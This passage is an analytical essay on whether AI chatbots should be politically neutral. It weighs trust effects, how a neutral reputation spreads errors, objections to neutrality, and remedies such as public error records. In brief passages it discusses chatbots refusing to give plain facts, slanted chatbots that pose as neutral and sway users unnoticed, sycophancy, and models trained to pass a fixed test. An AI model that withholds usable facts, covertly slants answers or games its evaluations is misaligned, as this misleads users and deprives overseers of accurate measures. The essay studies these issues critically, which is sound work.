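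The 28% penalty is also uncertain. It comes from an explicit warning, so a chatbot that leans to one side without such a warning might lose less. But the unwarned group didn't all see ChatGPT as neutral, so the penalty compared with a chatbot that everyone considered neutral could be larger. With the margin of error, the penalty ranges from 16% to 40%, as does the bonus needed when the camps are equal in size.

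The calculation also assumes that every user belongs to a camp. If instead 20% of users are independents who discount a partisan AI by 10%, and the rest divide evenly, the bonus has to reach 33%. The calculation further assumes that both camps have equal room to change their views. If the AI mostly argues for things its own camp already believes, it can't persuade them of much more, and its actual advantage among them will be smaller than *b*.

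People may also start or stop using a partisan AI. If a fifth of its opponents stop using it and an equal number of new users join from its own side, its number of users stays the same, but its total influence exceeds a neutral AI's once the bonus reaches about 19%, because it persuades the new users better than the ones who left. Allowing for these changes favours partisan AIs more than the simple calculation does.

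The more worrying implication concerns people who want to sway opinion. If an AI loses more influence by seeming opposed to users than it gains by seeming to be on their side, the best tool for these people is a slanted AI that looks neutral. Fisher and colleagues' unlabelled, slanted chatbots changed the budget choices of people from both parties, and only about half of the participants noticed the slant. A rule that rewarded chatbots for seeming neutral would not stop this and might make it easier. Rules need to require tests of the answers themselves, including over long conversations. Anthropic's published test covers only one reply to one prompt, and OpenAI's leaves out behaviour that involves web search.

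### A neutral reputation also spreads mistakes

Users who trust a neutral chatbot on true claims will also trust it on false ones. If users are split evenly between two camps and a chatbot on their own side persuades them no more than a neutral one, a partisan chatbot has an average effect of 0.86*E*, where *E* is the effect of a neutral chatbot. The same wrong answer therefore creates about 16% more false belief when it comes from a neutral chatbot. To spread no more false belief than a partisan chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, a neutral one would have to be wrong no more than 8.6% of the time. In this sense, rules that require neutrality but neglect accuracy increase the effect of errors.

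The reputation spreads correct answers just as effectively, so its overall effect depends on how often the chatbot is right. Averages from He and colleagues give a rough threshold. A correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by 0.93 points and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96, so a fact-checking chatbot improves trust in true headlines if it is right more than about 51% of the time. For false headlines the threshold is about 37%, because wrong verdicts did less harm. Both figures leave out verdicts of "unverifiable". Current chatbots easily clear these thresholds on claims that professionals have already checked. The margin looks thin on new and ambiguous posts, where Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time.

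An AI's average accuracy can also hide serious harm. If it sends someone to the wrong polling place, that person may not get to vote, however many questions about candidates' positions it answers correctly. Rule designers might therefore reasonably demand much higher accuracy on voting procedures than on general political questions.

Neutral chatbots may also have fewer people looking for their mistakes, because politicians and journalists who dislike a partisan chatbot have a reason to publicise its errors. If everyone trusts the same chatbot, its errors can last longer, since nobody discussing the topic has a different answer. This is a reason to want several independent chatbots, but they don't have to be partisan for their errors to differ.

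### Three objections to neutrality

Many researchers think full neutrality is impossible. Brookings cites a June 2025 study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that gives three reasons: the training text already contains biases, users bring political signals into the conversation, and a moderate position is still a political position. OpenAI, for example, wrote sample answers to show what objectivity looks like, and even those didn't score zero on its own bias test.

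A standard can be useful even if nobody meets it perfectly. No newspaper is perfectly accurate, but readers can still tell a careful one from a careless one. The gap between 66% and 97% on Anthropic's test is large enough to be meaningful. The Stanford researchers themselves suggest that companies approximate neutrality by declining some questions, presenting all reasonable views or labelling answers that aren't neutral.

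These approximations can conflict. The Stanford researchers treat a refusal as a safeguard, while OpenAI treats an unjustified one as a form of bias and Anthropic counts refusals against a model. Both views have some merit. Refusing to name the better candidate does a user little harm, but refusing to tell her last year's crime rate withholds a fact she could use to check a campaign claim. Refusals are also easy to get around, since most of the chatbots Brookings tested answered after one or two more requests.

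A second objection is that balance can mislead. Giving equal space to a well-supported claim and a baseless one makes them look equally credible. A careful middle position can also favour the status quo, and Harrison calls this a kind of slant. For example, a chatbot that answers every question about a new policy by recommending "careful consideration" may make doing nothing seem like the sensible choice.

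The usual reply is to require balance only where people reasonably disagree. Claude is supposed to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI's test penalises one-sided coverage only where more than one legitimate viewpoint exists. This is the right distinction, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and parties often disagree about that. Hall points out that what people consider a fact today may not be one tomorrow.

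Deciding which political questions are settled requires judgment. Companies could at least publish the questions they treat as settled, with the evidence for each. A critic could then challenge the entry on illegal voting or rent limits, instead of arguing about whether the whole chatbot is "woke".

The third objection is that openly partisan AIs would be more honest. Readers of a party newspaper know which side it is on. Hall sees some merit in offering models with different political views, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. He also asks whether it is good for people to use an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

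A chatbot's political label is honest only if it describes the chatbot's answers. The conservative chatbots Truth Search and Arya gave answers that only partly fit their label, so a user who chose either for its politics would have got something different from what she expected. Truth Search's conservative sources also weren't always relevant. According to Brookings, when asked whether the public should fund independent broadcasters, it cited articles on the Chinese Communist Party and on Trump at the United Nations.

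An honest label also protects people only partly, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning left most of ChatGPT's influence intact. But the warning clearly reduced that influence somewhat, and people can't discount a slant they don't notice. The case for openly partisan AIs is therefore much stronger when the alternative is hidden bias than when it is real balance.

Existing rules leave room for a compromise. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default with the user in control, businesses that build on Claude can give it their own perspective, and the federal order allows partisan judgments when a user asks for them. The voter could ask for the best conservative case on crime and know that she was reading one side. The underlying figure should be the same whichever case she asks for.

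### Remedies aimed at error

The most direct way to limit the harm from errors is to make fewer of them. A chatbot that looked up the state's crime statistics before answering could have told the voter 2 percent. OMB lets agencies ask for features that show where an answer came from, which helps careful readers. But few people click through to sources, so links can't replace checking the claim before the chatbot answers. Such checking probably helped the chatbots in He and colleagues' study get most headlines right.

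Checking claims works least well where people most want help. A claim from this morning's debate is not in any database, and experts may disagree about it for months. A chatbot can then say that it doesn't know, as the federal rules require when reliable information is incomplete. This makes it somewhat less persuasive, which is an advantage in such cases.

Published error records would help with the mistakes that remain. Feedback made Jones and colleagues' always-wrong chatbot much less persuasive, but ordinary users rarely get any, and they couldn't learn much from their own experience. Telling a chatbot that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time takes about 200 checked questions for each. Telling 90% from 88% takes about 3,800 for each. Testing organisations can easily check that many questions, unlike individual users.

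In the learning model from earlier, a record of 200 answers would also outweigh a user's starting impression. If a chatbot was right on half of them, trust in it would settle at 0.51 for someone who began by seeing it as a friend and 0.49 for someone who began by seeing it as an opponent. The model assumes that both users believe the record. This is plausible, since Zhang and Rand's participants accepted a one-line summary of how each party's voters had performed, even when it was unwelcome.

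Some of the material for a public record of AI errors already exists. GSA's contractors must report changes that make answers less truthful, and federal users can report answers that break the principles, but these reports go only to the government and the vendors. Publishing them would cost little. But a record built only from complaints would be misleading, because people complain more about errors that hurt their own side. A fair record would also need a fixed sample of questions people really ask, with as many answers that embarrass one party as the other. Testers would have to replace the sample regularly, or companies could train their models to pass the test.

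A company could also tell users about errors in their own conversations. For example, a chatbot with memory could open the next session by correcting a wrong crime figure it gave the day before. Judging by the experiment with the self-correcting chatbot Drew, companies would lose less trust by admitting mistakes than they may fear.

Whether people accept any of these corrections depends on who delivers them. A Republican may dismiss an error record published by a university he considers liberal, just as participants in the Twitter experiments discounted corrections from opponents. Sources that both sides trust would solve this, but few exist. A panel of fact-checkers from both parties could publish only the verdicts they agree on. But even professional fact-checkers agreed on only 64% of the posts that Renault and colleagues examined, so the panel would have to stay silent on many disputed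 claims.

Chatbots may be able to get some of the same benefit by citing people who speak against their own side's interest. For example, a chatbot could cite Republican officials who found no evidence of illegal voting in 2020, or left-leaning economists who oppose rent limits. Giving everyone the same citations would avoid a new form of sycophancy, because the chatbot wouldn't need to guess the user's politics.

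Checked answers should come first because they help even people who never read a correction and don't care who wrote it. Error records should come second because they would let users choose a chatbot by its accuracy and give regulators something to enforce that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of "woke". Shared sources are the slowest to build, but without them, error records may have little effect on loyal partisans.
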